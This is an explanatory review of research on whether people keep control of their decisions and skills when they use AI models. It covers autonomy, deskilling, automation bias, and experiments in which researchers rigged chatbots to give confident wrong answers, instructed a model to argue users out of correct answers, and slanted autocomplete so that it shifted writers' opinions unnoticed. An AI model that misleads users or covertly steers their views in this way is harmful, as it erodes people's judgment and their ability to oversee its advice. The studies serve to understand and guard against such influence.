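# AI as an assistant rather than a replacement: do users keep control of their decisions and their skills?

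## Assistance, delegation and how control is measured

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text, analyses documents or carries out tasks at a person's request. Most current assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People use assistants for thinking they used to do themselves, such as planning a project, weighing evidence or choosing between options. Psychologists, economists, doctors and computer scientists study how this affects people. Some study the final decision and how much control the person keeps over it, while others study what the person can do without the AI.

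Users can keep control of their decisions without keeping their skills, and vice versa. Someone may direct an AI closely for years and still forget how to do the work alone, or may hand over a chore without losing any skill. Researchers also use overlapping terms for control and skill, so the terms need some care.

### One shortlist, three requests

A manager has forty applications for a bookkeeping post and time to interview five people.

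She begins by asking an AI for criteria for judging a bookkeeper, and it lists twelve. She removes four, adds one because the firm uses an unusual accounting package, and then reads the forty files and ranks them. The AI has done a small part of the work, while she has set the goal, done the rest and judged the result. But if she had accepted all twelve criteria unchanged, the AI would have determined what counts as a good bookkeeper, and she would have ranked the files by standards she had never considered, however carefully she read them.

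Next she gives the AI her ranking and the files, and asks what is wrong with the ranking. The AI points out that she ranked one candidate twentieth, apparently because of a two-year gap in employment, but ranked another with a similar gap fourth. She rereads both files and might move the lower candidate up, or might keep the order because the higher candidate explained the gap in a letter. She chose the goal and made the ranking herself. The AI criticizes the ranking, and she decides whether the criticism is right and whether to change anything.

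Suppose she skips all this, uploads the files and asks for the best five. The AI ranks them, and she reads five names and sends five invitations. She is still nominally the judge, and she still sets the goal, though only loosely, because she has left the AI to decide what "best" means.

The requests for criteria and for a critique are *assistance*, in which the person still forms or examines the reasons for the result. The request for five names is *delegation*, in which the AI produces the result and the person accepts it, with or without a check. Checking that all five hold the required certificate, for example, catches some errors but leaves the reasons for the ranking unexamined. If she went back to the files and asked why the fifth candidate should come before the sixth, she would be using the AI's ranking as assistance, even though her request was the same. *Artificial Intelligence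 Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) draws a similar line in medicine, between systems whose summaries and forecasts feed a person's own understanding of a problem and systems whose outputs count as decisions that people merely monitor.

The manager can also delegate more than the list of names. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little instruction along the way. With access to the manager's mailbox and calendar, an agent could collect the applications, rank them, write to five people and book the room. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that handing over an entire task differs from taking advice, because the system may also plan and act on the person's behalf. They describe delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership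 and authority. The manager could hand over nearly all the execution and keep the authority, for instance by requiring her approval before the agent sends any message.

### The last word and the control behind it

Except in the case of the agent, invitations go out only if the manager sends them. She has the formal last word in all these versions of the story, so it cannot be what distinguishes them. *Control over a decision* also requires that she set the goal, be able to judge the AI's output, and reject it when there is reason to. She can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third. If she has five names and no files, she cannot judge the output, and ten minutes with the files is too little time to really judge it. Given the files and a free afternoon, she could judge the list but may still approve it without checking.

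Accepting an AI assistant's ranking doesn't by itself show that a user has lost control, because a user in control would also accept a good ranking after examining it. Loss of control becomes visible only when the ranking contains something the user should have rejected.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares someone who fails to govern herself to a political leader who holds office but has no real power. On one prominent family of accounts, people govern themselves when they endorse the motives they act on. Other accounts consider how they came to have those motives. Applied to the shortlist, these ideas suggest that the manager's choice is autonomous only if she would endorse the way it came about. Suppose the AI ranked everyone with a long commute lower, and the manager is content with the five names it gave her. On this view, it still matters whether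 she would accept the commute rule if she learned of it, even if the list would have been the same without the rule.

The endorsement may itself be a product of the influence. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), notes that a manipulated person's reflective judgments may be as tainted as her everyday ones. If a further judgment is needed to validate them, that judgment needs validating too, and so on. An AI could influence a user in this way by giving a fluent justification along with its ranking. Some philosophers therefore put less weight on endorsement and ask whether the person can respond to reasons, which is close to the notion of control used here, with its "when there is reason to".

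Philosophers also disagree about willing delegation. If autonomy is procedural, a manager who freely and knowingly decides to follow the AI still governs herself. Those who require "substantive independence" deny this, even if she delegated voluntarily. Experiments can't settle this dispute, but it explains why two people can agree on everything the manager did and still disagree about whether she has lost anything.

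### Names for what people hand over and what they lose

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines *cognitive offloading* as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. In work with AI, it means handing a limited part of a mental task to a tool while keeping charge of the reasoning, as when the manager has the AI add up each applicant's years of experience. *Cognitive surrender*, a term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The manager does this if she invites the AI's top-ranked candidate without opening his file, whether or not he turns out to be any good. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.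 The manager shows this bias if she reads in the file that the candidate has never kept books but invites him anyway because the AI ranked him first.

Whether offloading harms skill depends on what the learner hands over, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which reserves the term "answer offloading" for handing over the thinking a task is meant to build. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people rely more on their own memory when a tool becomes slower or more laborious to use, and more on the tool when it becomes easier. An assistant that answers in seconds would therefore probably encourage offloading strongly.

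*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person already had. *Skill formation* is acquiring a skill, and AI can hinder it without any existing skill being lost. A manager with twenty years of hiring experience can be deskilled. Her new deputy has only ever approved the AI's lists, so he has no hiring skill to lose yet. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators call this "never-skilling". The deputy therefore needs teaching, while the manager may need practice.

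Economists instead distinguish *automation*, in which a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do, from *augmentation*, in which it makes the worker more productive at tasks she still does. Engineers use the first word in much the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Both terms describe who or what does the work, but not who judges it. For example, a manager who fills three times as many posts by approving shortlists without reading them looks augmented in the firm's accounts, even though she has delegated all the shortlisting.

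### Control rooms and cockpits

Most of these worries are decades old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where engineers had left operators with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. She argued that skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching may be a novice again when a fault forces a takeover and makes the task harder than usual. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human monitor has no good basis for saying which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also suspected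 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She argued from existing studies of process control and flight, where minutes or seconds count, and granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The manager with her forty files is under no such pressure. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

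Another line of work tried to grade automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They distinguished four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be placed on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Near the middle, the computer suggests an action and waits for approval; a step higher, it acts unless the person objects in time; at the top, it acts and ignores the person. In the shortlist example, an AI that summarises files automates analysis, one that names five people automates the choice, and an agent that sends the invitations unless the manager objects by noon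 is higher on the scale for action too. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about operators of complex systems, agree with earlier criticism that such models may not describe what people actually do, and that the mismatch between prediction and real-life observation is frustrating. A level on the scale records what the system permits, so it does not show whether a manager whose approval is required reads what she approves.

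### Four kinds of evidence

**Planted wrong advice.** The most direct way to test whether people reject bad AI advice is to plant some. Researchers choose tasks with known answers, make the AI wrong on some of them without telling participants which, and count how often participants reject its suggestions. The *override rate* is the share of AI suggestions that a person rejects. It should be high for wrong suggestions and low for right ones. Suppose an AI advises two managers on 100 applicants, recommending "invite" or "do not invite" for each, and its advice is right for 80 applicants and wrong for 20.

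| | Right suggestions rejected (of 80) | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 20) | Overall override rate | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 4 (5%) | 16 (80%) | 20% | 92 |
| Manager B | 16 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 20% | 68 |

Both managers reject a fifth of the advice. Manager A rejects mostly bad advice and beats the AI's own score of 80. Manager B rejects good and bad advice indiscriminately, and would have done better by accepting all of it. An overall override rate is therefore nearly useless by itself.

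The method requires an agreed right answer, so it suits puzzles and settled cases better than choices like hiring. Researchers also choose the proportion of errors, and people who meet many errors may become warier than they would be at work. Because researchers usually set the task, the experiment cannot show whether people would have chosen that goal themselves.

A *removal test* compares the unaided performance of people who earlier worked with an AI and people who did not. The *removal effect* is the former AI users' average score minus the other group's. Suppose a firm trains one group of new recruiters with an AI and another without, then has everyone rank fresh applications without AI. If the former AI users average 62 points out of 100 and the others average 70, the removal effect is 62 − 70 = −8 points.

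The gap between the two groups could reflect either weaker skill formation or deskilling. If everyone started at 40, both groups improved but the AI users improved less, which is weaker skill formation. If everyone was a veteran who started at 70, the AI users got worse, which is deskilling. Telling these apart requires a score from before the AI arrived. The groups must also be comparable, because if the weaker recruiters chose to use the AI, some of the gap was there from the start. Random assignment solves this problem, though few employers would randomly deny a tool to half their staff for years. A removal test also doesn't measure how well people do with the AI, which may be what matters if it is always available.

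Researchers report such gaps in a few standard ways. An *effect size* commonly expresses a difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A gap of 8 points has an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 16. An *odds ratio* divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in another. If 60% of former AI users solve a problem (odds of 1.5 to 1) and 75% of the others do (3 to 1), the odds ratio is 0.5, although the first group's success rate is only a fifth lower. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. An interval of −14 to −2 around the recruiters' −8 would suggest a real deficit, while one of −18 to +2 would leave open the possibility that there was none.

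**Changes in opinion and in the sense of authorship.** When a question has no correct answer, researchers can test whether people's opinions move toward the AI's by asking for their views before and after they use it, or by comparing them with people who didn't use one. They can also ask people whether a finished text feels like their own. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains why adopting a belief from a chatbot differs from handing it a task, such as drafting a reply. Someone who adopts a belief about their partner may later act on it and base other beliefs on it.

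A changed opinion may or may not show that a user has lost control. A manager who drops her prejudice against employment gaps because the AI gave her a good argument has changed her mind for a reason, so she is still in control. A change counts against control only if there is reason to think that something other than the reasons caused it. Feelings of authorship are an imperfect measure too, because people may not notice what they hand over. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) makes this point about offloading at work and adds that people may misjudge the quality of the result.

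**Logs of real use** record people's conversations and clicks outside the laboratory, often for very large numbers of people, and largely avoid the need for questionnaires. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, list reasons to distrust what students say about their own AI use: they may want to look good, they may be unsure what counts as misuse, and they lack a shared vocabulary for the many ways of using a chatbot. But logs don't show what people do off the system. The manager's log would show her request to "rank these forty", but not whether she then sent the invitations at once or spent the afternoon reading the files.

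## Logic puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Logic puzzles are convenient for planting wrong advice because almost anyone can check the answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people first think of 10 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, an essay on the puzzle, quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who explain that $1.10 separates naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

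Puzzles of this kind make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check an answer that springs to mind. Shaw and Nave gave people seven of them, reworded so that knowing the originals would help less. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at the puzzles. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses in advance. A popular theory divides thinking into fast intuition ("System 1") and slow deliberation ("System 2"), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a "System 3". Their results are of interest whether or not one accepts that proposal.

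### A rigged chatbot

Participants with AI access saw a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could use it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions determined the chatbot's answer if someone asked about the puzzle. On about half of the trials, chosen at random, it gave the correct answer. On the rest it gave the tempting wrong one, confidently and with a short explanation. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the wrong answer would be 10 cents. On any other subject the chatbot behaved normally. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw remarked that people could have talked to it about Pokémon cards, and that a little checking would have exposed the wrong answers.

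In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

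The figure of 79.8% is easy to misread because the planted error was also the mistake that many people make unaided. Someone who typed "10 cents" after consulting the chatbot may already have had that answer in mind. The fall in accuracy measures the harm better. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all trials (45.8 − 31.5), although participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did (14.3 / 0.528). So in roughly a quarter of these consultations, people lost an answer they would have got right, and in most of the others they would have been wrong anyway.

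Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. The chatbot's advice was wrong about half the time, and their accuracy with it was about 51%, only five points above that of people working alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong advice did not report significantly less confidence.

Trust in AI was the best predictor of who followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave pooled the trials from the three experiments in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People adopted its answer on 73.2% of these trials, rejected it and solved the puzzle on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%. For each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it were more than four times as high. They were about half as high for each standard deviation of "need for cognition",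 the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and lower still for people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test. These last two relationships are less certain, because in the second experiment alone neither trait reliably predicted who would follow the chatbot's advice.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the chatbot and set a 30-second limit on each puzzle for about half of them. Everyone also solved one puzzle without AI, as a baseline. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, far more than people without the limit solved alone. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%. The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to accept a wrong answer. They followed 72.3% of the wrong advice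 with the limit and 74.6% without it. But people who rejected the wrong advice were more likely to give a different wrong answer if they had the time limit.

The third experiment tested a remedy. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot. However, they still accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

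The same people received both the pay and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback by itself. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the largest student experiment, the model argued either for the right answer in all of a student's first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

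Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the model 67% of the time if it had been right before, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, which ended on questions the students felt unsure about, 89% of those without feedback gave in to a model that had been wrong all four times before, and 90% gave in to one that had been right all four times. The instructions had warned all the students that the model might be wrong and told them to think critically.

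Feedback can therefore work without pay, and a general warning is a poor substitute for it. Jones and colleagues add that feedback is seldom this clear in everyday life. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a job application can be rejected for many reasons besides a bad cover letter. Their model was also told to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually aren't, so the percentages probably reflect what a determined adviser can achieve more than what happens in typical chatbot use.

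### Better answers on average, with little scrutiny

A chatbot that is wrong half the time is a laboratory device. To see what the results imply for a better one, suppose that people would go on solving 71.0% of puzzles when the chatbot is right and 31.5% when it is wrong, whatever its error rate. If it is right on a share *p* of puzzles, their overall accuracy is

71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*).

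People solve 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% when the chatbot is right and 31.5% when it is wrong. The break-even point is therefore *p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36, so access helps on average if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67% of the puzzles, a gain of 21 points, even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes. This average hides a loss on the puzzles the chatbot gets wrong. In a set of 100, there would be ten such puzzles, and people would solve about three of them, compared with between four and five if they worked alone.

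The same sum for the third experiment gives a less comfortable result for the remedy.

| Shaw and Nave's participants | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even share of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback improved performance in every column, including the one without AI. People who try harder have more to lose from bad advice, so the chatbot has to be more accurate before it helps them. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot lowered performance by 11.7 points in the unpaid group and 18.7 points in the paid group, even though the paid group rejected its errors twice as often. The break-even points are rough because the figures without AI in the third experiment come from a single puzzle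 per person.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the error rate. Jones and colleagues' results make this plausible when people get no feedback, since a bad record did little to reduce students' reliance in that case. With feedback the assumption fails, and people who often saw a chatbot make mistakes would presumably start to ignore it.

Average accuracy can also mislead researchers designing better assistants. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. With a single overall recommendation, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice on 61.8% of trials. When the researchers also broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations, the figure rose to 66.9%. It rose because participants followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling its right advice from its wrong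 advice. They would have reached 75% by accepting everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts reliance as "appropriate" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

### Is it surrender to follow a good adviser?

Nave conceded in the conference call that when the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it", and the paper acknowledges that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. A critic could add that the participants did not know the researchers had tampered with the chatbot. Many had presumably used ChatGPT before and found it good at simple arithmetic. A person who expects to solve 46% of the puzzles alone, and believes that the chatbot solves 95%, has a good reason to take its answer, so mistakes caused by the tampering are not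 evidence that the person reasoned poorly.

Checking an answer took little time, which weakens the critic's argument, but less than it first appears. Suppose a check takes five seconds and always catches a mistake. It costs 1.7 cents for someone who values their time at $12 an hour. If a correct answer earns 20 cents and the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the check is worth one cent on average, so skipping it is reasonable. At the true error rate of about half, the check is worth ten cents, so it should be made. Whether participants were wrong to skip checks therefore depends on how soon they should have realised that the chatbot was unreliable. In the third experiment, someone who consulted it on half of the six puzzles where it was available would have seen it fail only once or twice, which is little evidence against months of good experience.

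Jones and colleagues studied a longer record of failure, and their results partly support the critic. Students' trust started high and fell when feedback showed that the adviser was wrong, which is roughly how a sensible person treats an adviser with a good reputation. The trust of students without feedback is harder to defend. In two of the first four conversations, the consistently wrong model had disputed correct answers that they were sure of. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the consistently wrong model as mistaken more often than the consistently right one, yet they were just as ready to follow it on the next question.

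Shaw and Nave define "surrender" by minimal scrutiny, but they measure it by whether people adopt a wrong answer. A participant who reads the chatbot's explanation, thinks it over and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, even though she has only reasoned badly. Such cases are probably not rare, because most people find the planted answers plausible. Some of Jones and colleagues' students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the hint persuaded them 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation. Much of the model's influence therefore came from what it said in the exchange, so the students it persuaded that way had at least listened to its arguments.

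The critic is right that following a usually reliable chatbot can be rational, and that the experiments cannot show how much of the following was thoughtless. But that doesn't mean the person has kept control. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers because it has usually been right is delegating the decision, and is unable to reject the particular answers that are wrong. Delegating is also sensible only if the person knows how reliable the chatbot is. A user who never checks its answers and never gets feedback would keep deferring to it even if it became worse.

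### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, every participant had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also decline to judge. This matters for control because someone who can't assess the AI's output may still recognise that and hold back. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether the presence of an AI affects whether people hold back. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, preregistering four and using the other as a direct replication.

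All participants faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people remember such details, and the researchers expected internet text to contain little about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got the questions wrong. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the other questions correctly but failed on the one about Monica's car. The researchers chose the weaker model on purpose, to study the effect of having a bad answer available.

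In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers showed people the model's stored replies in the replication. The gap widened, with people declining 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The next three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. The first of the three also measured confidence.

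| Questions declined | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| AI on request, with a reminder of the payment at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically, with the same reminder | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that the AI would weaken this effect. But the effect of money on declining was modest and about the same with AI as without it. Money did make people more careful with the AI. In the first of these experiments, they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4, and the share they answered correctly rose from 10% to 17%. Pay without feedback helped somewhat, but these participants still scored well below the 33% that people achieved with the same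 money at stake and no AI.

When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. Across the last three experiments combined, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Since the AI group attempted more questions and got fewer right, the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of not knowing. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the drop in correct answers. The researchers accepted "a car" as a correct answer about Monica's vehicle, so people could score with a vague memory or a safe guess, but not by copying the AI's "Fiat 500".

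Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, their participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This only partly answers the critic, because whether it is reasonable to follow advice depends on what a person has grounds to believe about it, and nobody had told the participants that the questions were chosen to make the model fail. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering gains money on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so a person who thinks that an AI knows films well should answer. The study does show how much that belief can cost when it is false. Going by the reported shares, participants with money at stake in the first paid experiment lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about 1 cent without it.

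The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right. Fewer people saying "I don't know" could then be a benefit, since more of them would have the answer. Their participants also answered film trivia for small sums, whereas a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis from an AI can check it against professional knowledge and is responsible for a patient. The experiment with automatic answers is closer to ordinary use, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results and people see them without asking. Participants in that experiment had no money at stake and declined to answer about one question in eighty.

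## Essays written with an assistant that suggests text

Researchers can't score opinions on questions such as whether the death penalty should be legal as right or wrong, so they look for shifts in those opinions. Several experiments have done this with autocomplete, which shows a possible continuation of a sentence in grey in email programs and word processors. The writer can accept the suggestion by pressing tab or ignore it by typing on.

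Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an autocomplete running on GPT-3. For about half of the people with autocomplete, it had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and for the others, why it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

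The assistant had a larger effect on what people wrote (an effect size of about 0.5) than on the opinions they gave in the survey (about 0.2). Some people were probably in a hurry, since those who finished fastest wrote the most slanted posts. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still leaned towards the assistant's view.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

The 2023 experiment covered a single topic, and the researchers did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, in case stating them made participants feel bound by them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) extended that work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people.

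In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some of them received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. The scale ran from 1 for "no" through 3 for "not sure" to 5 for "yes" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People who had written with the assistant averaged almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone, roughly the difference that would result if half of them had each moved one step, for instance from 3 to 4.

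The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they each wrote about one of four issues. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. When one participant typed "In my view", the autocomplete added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, whether liberal or conservative, while the opinions of unaided writers did not change. The researchers measured only the short-term effect, so it is unknown whether the shift lasts.

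### Few people noticed, and warnings did not help

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The question was clumsy because people who found the suggestions reasonable but not balanced had no good way to answer. People evidently find bias harder to see when they agree with it. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which used the same wording, 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant shared their view, and 30% did when it opposed their view.

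Probably few people noticed the influence on themselves. A shift of half a point is clear in the averages of large groups, but a single writer cannot know what she would have thought after writing the same essay alone.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings about the bias to protect people, as similar warnings have done in research on misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, the senior author, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

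One explanation is that people could not resist the influence even when they knew about it. Another is that they considered the arguments and found them good, since the point about the Eighth Amendment is just as strong when it comes from a biased source. Well-informed writers should still have allowed for the arguments the assistant left out, but a warning does not tell them what those arguments are. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments became wary of a chatbot once they learned which of its answers were wrong, but nobody can give writers that kind of feedback about the death penalty.

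### Do people come to believe what they write?

Older research in psychology had found that getting people to state a view can move them towards it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that autocomplete does this by leading people to write things they then come to believe. People may change their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having written something they don't believe (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they see themselves writing, as they would infer a stranger's. Or writing one side's case may make its arguments easier to remember when they answer the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

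The first experiment also tested whether reading persuasive arguments could by itself explain the shift. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments for standardised testing before writing, and had no autocomplete. Their opinions shifted less than those of the people with autocomplete, although both groups saw similar reasons. This difference is the best evidence that the shift involves some loss of control.

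The comparison is weaker evidence that writing caused the gap. The list appeared once, before the essay, and a reader could skim it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as people wrote and continued their sentences. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would have to show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments and vary only whether people could use them. The preprint's abstract attributed the gap partly to people putting biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes only that making biased information easier to bring to mind does not fully explain the suggestions' influence.

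About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too, so accepting suggestions cannot explain their shift. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably began further from its position than most.

The writers may, however, have put the assistant's ideas into their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of this when they reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in words the writer had typed were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association may run the other way,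 because autocomplete continues what a person has begun, so someone already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about it. But people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than unaided writers did, and because people were assigned at random, that difference is hard to explain except by the assistant.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view and wrote rebuttals, and so ended up writing about the topics it had raised. A third read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then trusted them enough to start accepting them before reading to the end. Reading suggestions also took time, and writers with the assistant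 took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

Most of those interviewed felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any sentence. They also checked suggestions, usually by asking themselves whether they agreed. That check is a poor safeguard when all the suggestions favour one side. If there are six good arguments for standardised tests and six good arguments against them, and an assistant offers only the first six, a careful writer could examine each one, rightly accept it, and still end up with a lopsided opinion. Rejecting bad suggestions would not help her, because all the ones she received were good. She is in the same position as the manager who adopted the AI's criteria for a good bookkeeper and then read every file carefully.

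### Suggestions without a planted bias

In all of these experiments the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the results show what an autocomplete can do to people's opinions, not what current products do. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view to the assistant's, the model's suggestions in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment began to follow the writer, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete would probably echo people with firm views and have more influence on those who had not yet decided what to say. Naaman argues in Neuroscience News that deliberate bias in commercial systems has become "a very plausible scenario", but that is a concern about what companies might do.

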